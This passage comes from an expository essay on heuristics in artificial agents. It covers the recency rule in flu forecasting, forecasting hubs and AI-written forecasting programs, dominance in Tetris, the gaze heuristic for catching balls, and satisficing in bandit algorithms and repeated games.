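The number a sets how much of the latest change to carry forward. If a is 0, this is the recency rule. If a is 1, the forecast assumes that the figure will change by as much as it did last week, and the researchers call this the trend-recency rule. Values in between damp the trend. An invented outbreak with shares of 2.0%, 2.5%, 3.5%, 4.0% and 3.5% shows the differences:

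| Week | Actual share | Recency | Trend-recency | Damped trend (a = 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.22 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The trend-recency rule does better than the recency rule while flu is accelerating and worse after the peak, when it predicts a further rise.

On the real data, the mean absolute error was 0.20 for the recency rule, 0.19 for the trend-recency rule and 0.17 for the damped trend. The researchers had estimated the damped trend's parameter, 0.44, from CDC data for 2004 to 2007, so the most accurate method in their comparison had a fitted parameter. The exact value had little effect on the error. In a draft of the reply, they report trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and getting errors between 0.172 and 0.198.

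### How much psychology the rule needs

Katsikopoulos and colleagues link the recency rule to the "law of recency" that Thomas Brown published in 1838, according to which recent experiences come to mind more easily than distant ones. They also describe the rule as a case of naive forecasting, which statisticians have long used as a minimum standard for other methods. The flu test shows that the rule is useful, but it is weak evidence that psychology was needed to find it, because an engineer could have found the rule in a forecasting textbook without studying people.

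A rule for predicting which customers will buy again more plausibly comes from human practice. Managers at an airline and a clothing company told researchers that they treated customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase. Wübben and von Wangenheim compared this rule with a standard statistical model fitted to the first half of the purchase records. The rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's, while the model misclassified 27% and 25%. The two methods tied at an online music shop.

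Gigerenzer's second example is a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. People often round numbers, which makes them easier to remember, so Jung and colleagues built a method that selects a few variables, fits their weights by regression and rounds the weights to whole numbers. Applied to 165,000 court cases, it produced a score based only on age and earlier failures to appear in court. The score matched machine-learning models that used all 64 variables at predicting which defendants would fail to appear. Rounding lets a judge add up the score and check it, but a computer doesn't need it because it can store weights to many decimal places.

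### Was Google's model a fair rival?

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) points out that the developers of Google Flu Trends meant it to supplement the CDC's reports. For most of the time it ran, it estimated flu from searches alone, while the recency rule started from the latest official figure. The comparison therefore mixes two questions, whether a simple method is better than a complex one and whether last week's cases predict flu better than this week's searches. The regression in the same test used the same information as the recency rule and did about equally well.

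Statisticians could also build a better model than Google's from searches. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* compares Google's model with newer ones that also used only search data. In the 2011–12 season, Google's model had a mean absolute error of 0.55 percentage points, and the best new model had an error of 0.13. During the swine flu season of 2009–10, however, Google's model was more accurate, with an error of 0.32 compared with 0.45 for the new model.

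Kandula and Shaman asked what Google's estimates could add to the official figures. Each week, they trained a program called a random forest on past data to correct Google's current estimate, using that estimate and the estimates and official figures from the three previous weeks. This reduced Google's mean squared error by 44% overall, and by 80% in 2012–13, its worst season. On average, the corrected estimate was closer to the final figure than the CDC's first report for the same week, which came out days later. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts for one to four weeks ahead reduced the error in every season, at every distance ahead, and in all but two of the regions.

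Other researchers had already found in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* that adding Google's estimates to a model based on past flu levels cut its error on new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how many weeks of data the model learned from. So the searches contained useful information, even though Google's own model did not use it well.

### Models that combine searches with recent cases

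ARGO, which Yang, Santillana and Kou introduced in 2015, uses a single regression to predict this week's flu level from the levels of the past year and current searches for many flu-related terms. A penalty on the weights removes inputs that add little. ARGO refits all the weights every week using the last two years of data, so a search term that has become misleading soon loses its influence. In the original study, ARGO's error for the United States as a whole was smaller than the naive rule's.

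Researchers have since adapted the method to smaller areas and other diseases. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States* reports that versions for single states, which also used health records, did better than both Google Flu Trends and a model based on the past 52 weeks of cases. *Advances in using Internet searches to track dengue* compares ARGO with several simpler methods. ARGO beat all of them on nearly every measure in Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Singapore, but not in Taiwan. For COVID-19 admissions, *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data* (2022) reports that the adapted method reduced mean absolute error by an average of about 25% compared with a group of other methods that included the naive rule.

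These studies mostly looked back at past seasons, and what their designers already knew about those seasons could have influenced them. *Using electronic health records and Internet search information for accurate influenza forecasting* guards against this by fixing every setting before testing the model on the following 16 months. The results for ARGO still suggest that a machine should use last week's figure as an input rather than repeat it. Katsikopoulos and colleagues had argued that even choosing the best 45 search terms out of 50 million did not prevent Google's failure, but this argument is weaker against models that choose their terms again each week.

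### Forecasting hubs

Real-time tests avoid the problem of hindsight. Since 2013, the CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge called FluSight, in which research teams submit predictions every week before anyone knows the outcome. A similar hub collects forecasts for COVID-19. Both compare the entries with a persistence baseline, which follows the recency rule by using the latest figure as its central forecast for all the coming weeks, and adds a range of uncertainty. The CDC also combines the entries into an ensemble by taking their median.

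Since 2021 the flu teams have predicted hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. CDC judges them by the weighted interval score, which rewards ranges that are narrow but still contain the outcome. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the range)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a team gives an 80% range of 40 to 60 admissions (so α is 0.2) and the outcome is 65. Its score is 20 + 10 × 5 = 70. A wider range of 30 to 70 would have scored 40. The full score is a weighted average over several such ranges and the error of the central forecast.

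*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for those two seasons, and CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* covers the next. The table leaves out CDC's own ensemble.

| Season | Models from teams | Better than the baseline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| 2022–23 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
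| 2023–24 | 28 | 19 | 68% |

For 2023–24, CDC scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to places with many admissions. On that scale, 7 of 21 models would have beaten the baseline in 2021–22 and 10 of 16 in 2022–23, so the improvement after the first season does not depend on the choice of scale. Cramer and colleagues found in 2022 that about two thirds of models of COVID-19 deaths did better than a naive baseline.

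The poor results of 2021–22 fit Gigerenzer's principle well. That season had an unusual second wave in spring, and the teams had little past data on hospital admissions to learn from. The following season was also unusual, with an early start and a peak in December, yet most models beat the baseline. A team that only wants to do no worse than persistence has good reason to keep checking its forecasts against the baseline.

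The ensemble has a much better record than most of its members. It beat the baseline in all three seasons, and in 2023–24 it did better than 27 of the 28 models. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten seasons and found the ensemble among the top forecasts in every one, while no single type of model was consistently best. These results support the suggestion by Moss and by Ben Taieb and Taylor to average several models.

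Katsikopoulos and colleagues were right that averaging does not remove the danger of sudden change. The ensemble's 95% ranges should contain the outcome in about 95% of places, but in one week of the rapid rise in November 2022, the ranges for its one-week forecasts contained it in only 29%.

The best method also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Gigerenzer describes a study by Aiken and colleagues in which none of four statistical and machine-learning models beat the recency rule one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. This makes sense, because last week's figure is a better guide to this week than to next month. He also cites a study of the disrupted period from February 2021 to May 2022. Exponential smoothing, which averages past figures but gives recent ones more weight, did best in that study, and no other model consistently beat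 the recency rule.

### Forecasting programs written by AI

Language models can now write the forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. A search procedure selects which versions to develop further, so the system can return to an earlier version when a series of changes stops improving the score.

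The researchers applied the system to COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, it chose a program based on its results over the previous six weeks. Its average weighted interval score was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. In further experiments, the system produced 14 models that beat the ensemble.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that the system's advantage came from being tested retrospectively. The system had used the final, corrected admission figures, while the hub's teams had only provisional ones. Where later revisions changed the latest figure by no more than 1%, the system and the ensemble scored the same. Where they changed it by more than a quarter, the system scored 31% better. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week accounted for a fifth of the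 total advantage. The recency rule had the same kind of hindsight when its error was 0.20 on the final flu figures.

Google then began submitting forecasts to the hubs in real time. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors. For the 2025–26 season, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues combined many AI-written models into one forecast. They report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (2026) that it consistently matched or beat the hubs' ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leader board for all three diseases.

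This is better evidence against a general preference for simple rules than any of the retrospective studies. Gigerenzer had chosen flu as an example of an unstable world, and an automated search through complex programs produced better flu forecasts than expert teams did. The flu ensemble had beaten the persistence baseline in the three earlier seasons, so the AI-written models probably beat that baseline too. They also worked for RSV, for which they had little past data. However, they received new figures every week, whereas Google's 2008 model relied on patterns from earlier years. A single season is also little evidence of how well they would forecast an outbreak as unexpected as the swine flu of 2009.

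## Tetris and catching a ball

In many tasks, each decision affects the next. A badly placed piece in Tetris leaves a gap that gets in the way for many turns, and a fielder who sets off in the wrong direction has further to run a second later. Small errors can build up in these tasks, so a rule that does well on separate comparisons, such as which of two cities is larger, may do badly.

### Why a program cannot plan a whole game of Tetris

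In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a grid, usually 20 rows high and 10 columns wide. The player rotates each piece and moves it sideways before it lands. A full row disappears, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Researchers usually award one point for each cleared row.

Each of the 200 squares on a Tetris board can be full or empty, and any of seven pieces may be falling. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, put the number of states at about 7 × 2^200, or roughly 10^61, far too many for a program to store the best move for each. *Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate* proves that clearing as many rows as possible is NP-complete, even when the player knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance. The proof applies to a complicated starting board rather than an empty one, but a player in an ordinary game has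 the added difficulty of not knowing which pieces are coming.

Most programs instead score each possible placement using a few features of the board. Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average player, chose six features and adjusted their weights by trial and error:

score = −4 × holes − wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

Holes are empty squares buried under full ones, and wells are narrow gaps between full squares. A transition is a change from full to empty, or the reverse, along a row or column. The last feature adds to the score of placements that complete rows. The program plays the placement with the highest score. It cleared 660,000 rows per game on average and was the best artificial player until 2008. Five of the formula's six weights have the same size, so it is close to tallying.

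Later programs found their weights automatically. One of them, BCTS, used two more features and cleared 35 million rows per game. In 2013, a learning algorithm called CBMPI reached 51 million.

### Ruling out placements without exact weights

Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, asked how well a player could choose without a good scoring formula. They used the dominance conditions that Şimşek had measured in pairs of options. This invented example shows three placements of the same piece, with features that all count against a placement:

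| Placement | Holes | Row transitions | Landing height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 22 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 21 | 5 |

A and C both rule out B by simple dominance, but neither rules out the other, because C has one fewer hole but one more transition than A. If a hole matters more than a transition, C also rules out A by cumulative dominance and is the only placement worth considering.

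A piece can have up to 34 possible placements, and the median is 17. Algorta and Şimşek report that simple dominance cut the median to 3 and cumulative dominance cut it to 1. So in at least half of the turns, a player who knew only whether each feature helps or hurts and how the features rank in importance had a single placement left. The reduction would also narrow the search for a program that looks ahead, as a move filter does in chess.

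The researchers judged placements by BCTS's weights, so a discarded placement is one that BCTS would have scored lower, which does not prove that it is worse in perfect play. A referee for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, argued that anyone who has played Tetris can see from the list of features why dominance would remove bad moves. The finding might therefore show only that well-chosen features make decisions easy. This objection has some merit, because people had designed these features by hand over many years, and a program that had only the raw squares would have no features to compare for dominance.

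The study also doesn't show that people choose placements this way. Algorta and Şimşek say that how players decide where to put a piece is an open question. Lindstedt (2017), in *The Building Blocks of Expertise*, notes that a model of human play weighs the features differently from programs trained to survive as long as possible. He expects that weights fitted to human play would have strengthened the results for human games. The study found a regularity in the game, but the idea of looking for it came from psychology, since *Bounded Rationality for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes research on two simple human heuristics as the foundation for the cut from 17 placements to 1.

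### Pulling weights towards equality

A program that has to learn the weights can use the same kind of knowledge. Ridge regression, which Parpart and colleagues used to connect heuristics with statistical models, pulls every weight towards zero. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, pull the weights towards one another. For ordinary prediction, their method, called STEW, minimises

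squared prediction error + λ × Σ (βᵢ − βⱼ)²

where the sum runs over every pair of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights of 3 and 1 have a penalty of 4λ, while weights of 2 and 2 have none. A ridge penalty of the same strength would be 10λ for the first pair and 8λ for the second, so it would still favour smaller weights. As λ grows, STEW approaches a model with equal weights.

Equal weights make sense only if every feature counts in the same direction. The user therefore reverses features such as holes, which count against a placement, before the program starts learning. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) traces the idea of shrinking weights towards their average back to early work on psychological testing.

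In Tetris, the program learns by simulation. At each turn it tries every placement seven times, continuing for ten moves each time. It plays the placement that cleared the most rows on average and adds this choice to its training examples. It then refits its weights, with the STEW penalty, so that its formula favours the choices it has made so far. A piece has at most 34 placements, so one turn takes at most 34 × 7 × 10 = 2,380 simulated moves.

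Lichtenberg and Şimşek ran the program 100 times on a smaller board of 10 rows by 10 columns. With STEW, it averaged more than 1,000 cleared rows per game after three training examples. It needed considerably more examples to match that when it used a ridge penalty, only positive weights, or no penalty. After 100 turns of training, the program averaged 4,800 rows and had simulated at most 238,000 moves. CBMPI had needed 8 million simulated moves per round of training to get its best results, and it did much worse with budgets like the new program's.

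Every version of the program had a lot of help, because it discarded dominated placements and took the directions of the features from BCTS, which already played well. The comparison between penalties is fair because all the versions had this help, but the result after three examples does not measure learning from scratch.

In ordinary prediction, STEW beat two standard penalised methods on five of 13 real datasets where the direction of each feature's effect was known, and roughly matched them on the rest. But in simulations with 200 features, 90% of which had no effect on the outcome, methods that can set a weight to exactly zero did better than STEW over much of the range. Assuming equal weights works well when someone has already picked out relevant features, as in Tetris, but poorly when most of the features are useless.

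### Learning the directions first

A follow-up paper, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019), withheld the directions from the program. Learning became considerably slower, which surprised the researchers because finding a feature's direction is usually easy. They suspected that estimating directions and exact weights at the same time made the task harder.

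Their solution resembles advice that Benjamin Franklin gave the scientist Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin listed the reasons for and against a decision in two columns, and only then estimated how much each reason mattered. The program likewise first counts how often each feature is higher and how often it is lower in the chosen placement than in the alternatives. It decides a feature's direction once the difference between the two counts is unlikely to be due to chance. With a 5% threshold, for example, 9 cases out of 10 would be enough but 7 would not.

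The program first works out the direction of each feature. During this stage, it gives equal weight to the features whose directions it has determined and ignores the others. Once it has determined them all, it starts to fit the weights with the STEW penalty, which it gradually relaxes. In one run it made this change after 36 turns. The program soon played almost as well as one that was given the directions from the start, and after 400 turns it played much better than the other methods that had to learn them.

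This program starts from equal weights, which helps it early on, and moves away from them as it gathers examples. A program that copied tallying would keep its equal weights however much it learned. Starting from equal weights mainly speeds up learning. In Lichtenberg and Şimşek's simulations of ordinary prediction, STEW and ridge regression were equally accurate once they had enough data.

### Running so that the angle stays constant

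A baseball outfielder has about three seconds to reach a ball whose path depends on its speed, its spin, the wind and air resistance. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that this path is too complicated for a player to model precisely. They propose that players use the gaze heuristic instead. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant.

The rule works because of a simple piece of geometry. If the ball is at height h and horizontal distance d from the player, the angle of gaze α satisfies

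tan α = h / d

Suppose the ball is 20 metres up and 20 metres away along the ground, so the player sees it at an angle of 45 degrees. To keep that angle, the player has to be 10 metres away when the ball is 10 metres up, and 1 metre away when it is 1 metre up, and so reaches the ball as it lands. If the angle falls, the ball will land in front of the player, and if it rises, the ball will pass overhead. The player never has to work out where the ball will land.

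This version suits a ball that is already high in the air. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman proposed a related rule for the whole flight. For a player standing where the ball will land, and ignoring air resistance,

tan α = g × t / (2v)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since the hit and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. A player elsewhere can run so as to make it rise steadily, a strategy called optic acceleration cancellation.

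Other researchers think that people predict the ball's path. In experiments, people looked ahead to where a thrown tennis ball would bounce, and they seemed to use knowledge of gravity to time a catch. The best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and wait there, which they could not do if they relied only on what they currently see.

### One model for tracking and predicting

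Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, tried to explain both kinds of behaviour with a single model. Their simulated catcher chooses how to run and where to look so as to minimise

J = final distance from the ball + uncertainty + effort

with a weight on each part. The distance is squared, and the uncertainty is about the positions and speeds of the ball and the catcher, both during the run and at the end. The catcher plans a series of movements, makes the first one, observes the ball again and makes a new plan. Nobody programmed it to keep any angle constant.

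The researchers gave the catcher some human limits. It sees the ball less accurately towards the edge of its field of view, and it runs more slowly backwards than forwards. They based its running speeds on data from Usain Bolt's sprint and on records for running backwards.

In one simulation, the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. It watched the ball throughout. The tangent of its gaze angle rose steadily, as Chapman's rule requires, and the direction to the ball stayed constant to within 5 degrees. The catcher's movements matched four heuristics from the research literature about as closely as human players' movements did.

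None of the four heuristics described what the catcher did when the ball went overhead and running backwards would have been too slow. The catcher turned away, ran forwards at full speed towards the predicted landing point, and turned back in time to track the ball at the end.

The researchers then varied how unpredictable the ball was and how long the catcher took to react:

| Ball's flight | Reaction time | Behaviour of the simulated catcher |
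|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Short | Turns to the ball early and tracks it to the end |
| Predictable | Long | Runs to the predicted point without looking back |
| Unpredictable | Short to moderate | Switches several times between looking and running |
| Unpredictable | Long | Misses the ball |

These results are for cases where the catcher had to turn away from the ball. From easier starting positions, a catcher facing an unpredictable ball relied on tracking alone.

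The model weakens one argument for the gaze heuristic. A player whose angle of gaze changes steadily may be following a simple rule, but an agent that plans every step would show the same pattern. The simulations don't establish whether people follow the rule or plan each step.

They also don't show that a robot should plan. "Optimal" in the title refers to J, which doesn't include the computation used. The simulated catcher solves a difficult optimisation problem at every step, while the gaze heuristic requires measuring only one angle. If both lead to the same catch, the heuristic is the better program for a cheap processor. Under bounded optimality, any delay from planning would also count against the planner.

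An agent's goals also affect how much it should predict. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best ways to pursue a target that moves at a constant velocity. These range from heading straight for the target's predicted position to moving towards its current position. If the agent only wants to minimize effort, it should rely mostly on prediction.

### From outfielders to robots

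Thomas Sugar, Michael McBeath and colleagues tried Chapman's rule on real mobile robots in 2006. The balls came straight at the robots, which could move only forwards and backwards. The robots did better when the camera turned to follow the ball than when it pointed in a fixed direction. The test showed that the rule can work on a machine, though only in a simple version of the task.

Belousov and colleagues' results suggest that a robot may not need the same mix of tracking and prediction as a person. They note that people have noisier senses and slower reactions than artificial control systems. Their simulated catcher turned away from the ball because it was modelled on people, who run slowly backwards. A robot that can drive equally fast in every direction while its camera follows the ball does not have to choose between looking and running, so it could keep tracking in cases where a person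 would have to predict.

The geometry behind the gaze heuristic applies to any body, human or machine. Many homing missiles use proportional navigation, turning to stop the target's direction from changing. Engineers had developed this method by 1950, well before Chapman wrote about outfielders, so they didn't need a theory of human catching to find it. A robot that learns to catch could use the geometry more flexibly than a fixed rule does. If its designers gave it the rate of change of the angle as an input, it could learn from practice how strongly to respond and when to rely on a prediction instead.

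## Satisficing in artificial agents

Satisficing, or taking the first option that meets a set standard, is harder to transfer to a machine than the gaze heuristic because someone has to choose the standard. A house seller can settle on a price from experience, but a machine needs a number, and the best number depends on how much time or computation it takes to look at one more option.

### The price of another look

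Suppose an option can be worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each look costs c. The agent takes the first option worth more than its aspiration level a. An option passes with probability 1 − a, so the agent needs 1/(1 − a) looks on average, and the options it accepts are worth (1 + a)/2 on average. Its expected net result is

(1 + a)/2 − c/(1 − a)

which is highest when

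a = 1 − √(2c)

If each look subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, the best level is 0.80 and the search takes five looks on average. At that level, another look has a 20% chance of finding something better, and the average improvement is 0.10 if it does. The expected gain is therefore 0.02, equal to the amount the look subtracts.

If each look subtracts only 0.0002 for a machine, a hundredth of the amount for the person, the machine's best level is 0.98 and its search takes 50 looks. The table shows what happens if the person and the machine swap levels.

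| Aspiration level | Average looks | Net result if a look costs 0.02 | Net result if a look costs 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.899 |
| 0.98 | 50 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

Satisficing suits both the person and the machine, but they need different aspiration levels. A machine with the person's level gives up about 8% of what it could have earned, and a person with the machine's level ends up slightly worse off than if she had never started looking. On a short list, the machine's search hardly counts as satisficing, because with 20 options and a level of 0.98 it would look through the whole list about two times in three.

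The formula also requires the agent to know how good the options tend to be, and Simon objected to calculating the best stopping point for this reason. If the options actually range from 0 to 0.7, an agent with a level of 0.80 never stops searching unless it lowers the level, as Simon's house seller does.

### Learning which options are good enough

In the model above, the agent learns exactly what an option is worth by looking at it once. Often an agent can learn this only by trying the option repeatedly, as a website does when it tests advertisements. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. At each turn the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward that partly depends on chance. It has to divide its turns between trying unfamiliar options and using the ones that have done well.

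Most bandit algorithms are designed to find the best option eventually. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) shows that this can work badly when there are many options and time matters. In its simplest example, each of K options gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1. After t turns, the chance of having found the best option is at most t/K, whatever the algorithm. An agent that accepts any option within ε of the maximum can expect to find one in about 1/ε turns, however large K is.

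Thompson sampling is a popular algorithm that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. With an unlimited supply of options, there is always a better one still untried, so the algorithm never uses the same option twice. Russo and Van Roy's satisficing version picks each option with the probability that it is the first satisfactory one, so it returns to a satisfactory option once it has found one.

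They compare Thompson sampling with the satisficing version by discounted regret, which gives each turn α times the weight of the turn before. With α = 0.99, the weights add up to 100 turns. Thompson sampling earns 0.5 a turn on average when it could have earned nearly 1, so its total regret is 50. The regret of the satisficing version is at most 1/√(1 − α), or 10. A rough calculation gives the same figure. With ε = 0.1, the search takes ten turns and loses about 0.5 on each, or 5 in all. The option it settles on is on average 0.05 below the maximum, which loses another 5 over 100 turns. The best ε here is √(1 − α), so an agent that gives later turns more weight should set a higher standard, as should an agent that loses less on each look.

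Satisficing also reduces how much the agent has to learn. By Russo and Van Roy's measure, identifying the best of a million options takes about 20 bits of information. Identifying the first option within 0.05 of the maximum takes fewer than six bits, and this doesn't change as the number of options grows.

In a simulation based on the advertising problem, the agent had 50 turns to choose among 400 options, whose rewards depended partly on known features and partly on the individual option. The satisficing algorithm earned an average of 1.21 per turn, compared with 0.67 for Thompson sampling. A satisficing version that ignored the features earned 0.79. Most of the gain therefore came from combining satisficing with generalising from one option to similar ones.

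### Regret against a satisfactory level

Ordinary regret counts any shortfall from the best option, while satisficing regret counts only the shortfall below a threshold S:

Σ max(S − average reward of the chosen option, 0)

Suppose the threshold S is 0.90 and the options pay 0.95, 0.92 and 0.70 on average. An agent that uses the 0.92 option for 100 turns has an ordinary regret of 3 and a satisficing regret of 0. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) adds a requirement called sufficiency, which sets how confident the agent must be that its option meets the threshold.

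Satisficing regret allows a much stronger guarantee than ordinary regret. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) describes an algorithm by Michel and colleagues whose expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how long it runs, provided that at least one option exceeds the threshold. Even with the best algorithms, ordinary regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of turns, because the learner must keep checking whether some neglected option is slightly better.

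Feng and colleagues extended the result to problems with infinitely many options, such as setting a price. Their method, SELECT, works in rounds:

1. Run an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and pick one of the options it tried, at random.
2. Use that option for a fixed number of turns.
3. Keep using it for as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward stays above the threshold.
4. If the estimate falls below the threshold, start a new and longer round.

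As in the search model, an ambitious standard has a large drawback, because the limit on regret is inversely proportional to the gap between the best option and the threshold. If the best option yields 0.90, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.89 makes the limit about ten times as large. When no option reaches the threshold, SELECT has roughly the same guarantee as the ordinary algorithm it contains.

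SELECT takes its objective from Simon, but its procedure comes from statistics and bears little resemblance to the way people search. The objective suits many machines because their owners already have a target to meet. For example, a cloud service operator may have promised to answer 99% of requests within a certain time, and gains little by exceeding that.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule closer to animal behaviour. It gives each option the value

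share of past turns spent on the option × (its average reward − S)

and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose an agent has spent 90 turns on option A, which paid 0.60 on average, and 10 on option B, which paid 0.50. If S is 0.55, A scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B scores −0.005, so the agent stays with A. If S is 0.80, A scores −0.18 and B scores −0.03, so it tries B. The agent prefers familiar options when one of them is satisfactory and unfamiliar ones when none is. Foraging animals show a similar switch, since they tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake falls short of what they need.

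The satisficing rule does best when its threshold, S, lies between the averages of the best and second-best options, but an agent that knew those averages would not need to learn which option is best. If S is higher than any option's average, the agent never settles on one. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues reduced regret by adjusting S as the agent gathered evidence.

### Changing conditions and fixed budgets

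*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that a satisficing learner loses its constant limit on regret if its environment changes even once at an unknown time. With L stable periods over T turns, the best achievable satisficing regret grows in proportion to L × log T. An agent that knew when the changes would occur could restart at each one and avoid the dependence on T. An agent without those dates has to distinguish a real decline from a run of low rewards by chance, and it incurs regret either by waiting too long or by abandoning a good option. The constant limit returns if one option is always satisfactory and no satisfactory option ever becomes unsatisfactory.

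Even so, staying above a fixed level, as satisficing does, is much easier than keeping up with the best option as it changes. Algorithms that try to follow the best option through every change have regret that grows roughly with √(L × T), where L is the number of stable periods and T is the number of turns. For two stable periods and a million turns, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,400, compared with about 28 for satisficing's L × log T. The two figures measure shortfalls from different standards, the first from the best option at the time and the second from a fixed level.

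Fixed budgets cause a different problem. A cloud operator with a set amount of computing for the month could easily meet its target in the first week and then run out. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, adapted SELECT to such cases by holding part of the budget in reserve and also monitoring how fast each candidate uses resources. A candidate can be a mixture of options that the agent picks between at random. The new version keeps a constant limit on satisficing regret if some mixture meets the threshold within the budget. An ordinary algorithm can fail by this measure even when its total reward is nearly optimal, because a very good week doesn't make up for a week below the target.

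### Aspirations in repeated games

When two agents meet repeatedly, the value of an option also depends on how the other agent responds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but two players who keep defecting get a third of the points they would have got by cooperating.

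Economists and computer scientists had applied aspiration levels to such games by the early 2000s. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested S++, an algorithm that builds on this work. Before play starts, S++ analyses the game and computes a set of strategies, called experts. The version tested with people has 13. Five of them each offer the partner a particular compromise and, if the partner departs from it, punish the partner until the departure has brought no gain. Five others follow the same compromises without punishing. The rest include a simple learning program and a cautious strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff.

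S++ then repeats a cycle. It discards every expert whose best possible payoff is below its current aspiration level, picks one of the rest by a satisficing rule, and follows it for m rounds. Afterwards it updates the aspiration level α using the average payoff R from those rounds:

new α = λᵐ × α + (1 − λᵐ) × R

λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the level α moves. Suppose α starts at 3.5, λ is 0.9, the level changes after every round, and two copies of the algorithm both defect. Each earns 1 point a round, so the level falls to 3.25, then 3.03, then 2.82. Mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3 points, falls short of the level at first but exceeds it after three rounds. If both players then settle on cooperation, neither has a reason to look further. The researchers saw this pattern in the game of Chicken, where S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair strategies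 when that failed.

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms in the 144 distinct types of two-player game with two actions per player. They used six measures of success and games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. S++ ranked first or second on every measure at every length. Other algorithms chose among experts by different rules, and some versions used a simpler set of experts, so readers can see how much the satisficing part contributed.

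| Rule for choosing an expert | Average rank with the full set of experts | Average rank with a simpler set |
|---|---|---|
| S++ (aspiration level) | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| EEE (mostly the expert with the best record) | 9.1 | 15.7 |
| Exp3 (minimises regret) | 17.2 | 20.9 |

S++ with the simpler experts still ranked above both rivals with the full set, which is good evidence that the aspiration level itself helped. Algorithms that minimise regret did poorly, although they are central to the best poker programs. A likely reason is that they compare their payoff with what another strategy would have earned against the same moves by the partner. Defecting always looks better by that measure in the prisoner's dilemma, because it leaves out how the partner would have reacted.

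S++ was less successful with people. In four games, a person and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. The researchers then added short messages, such as proposals, threats and praise, which S++ could choose to match its current strategy, and called the new version S#. In the final study, 66 participants played three games without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# that exchanged messages cooperated more than either kind of pair, partly because they kept their promises and rarely stopped cooperating once they had started.

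The satisficing rule therefore explains the success against other programs, but cooperation with people depended on communication. A later paper, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, confirms that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot send messages. Satisficing also does not save S++ much computation, because S++ works out all its strategies in advance. The aspiration level helps because it gives two players a way to settle on the same compromise.

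### Settling for less as a safety measure

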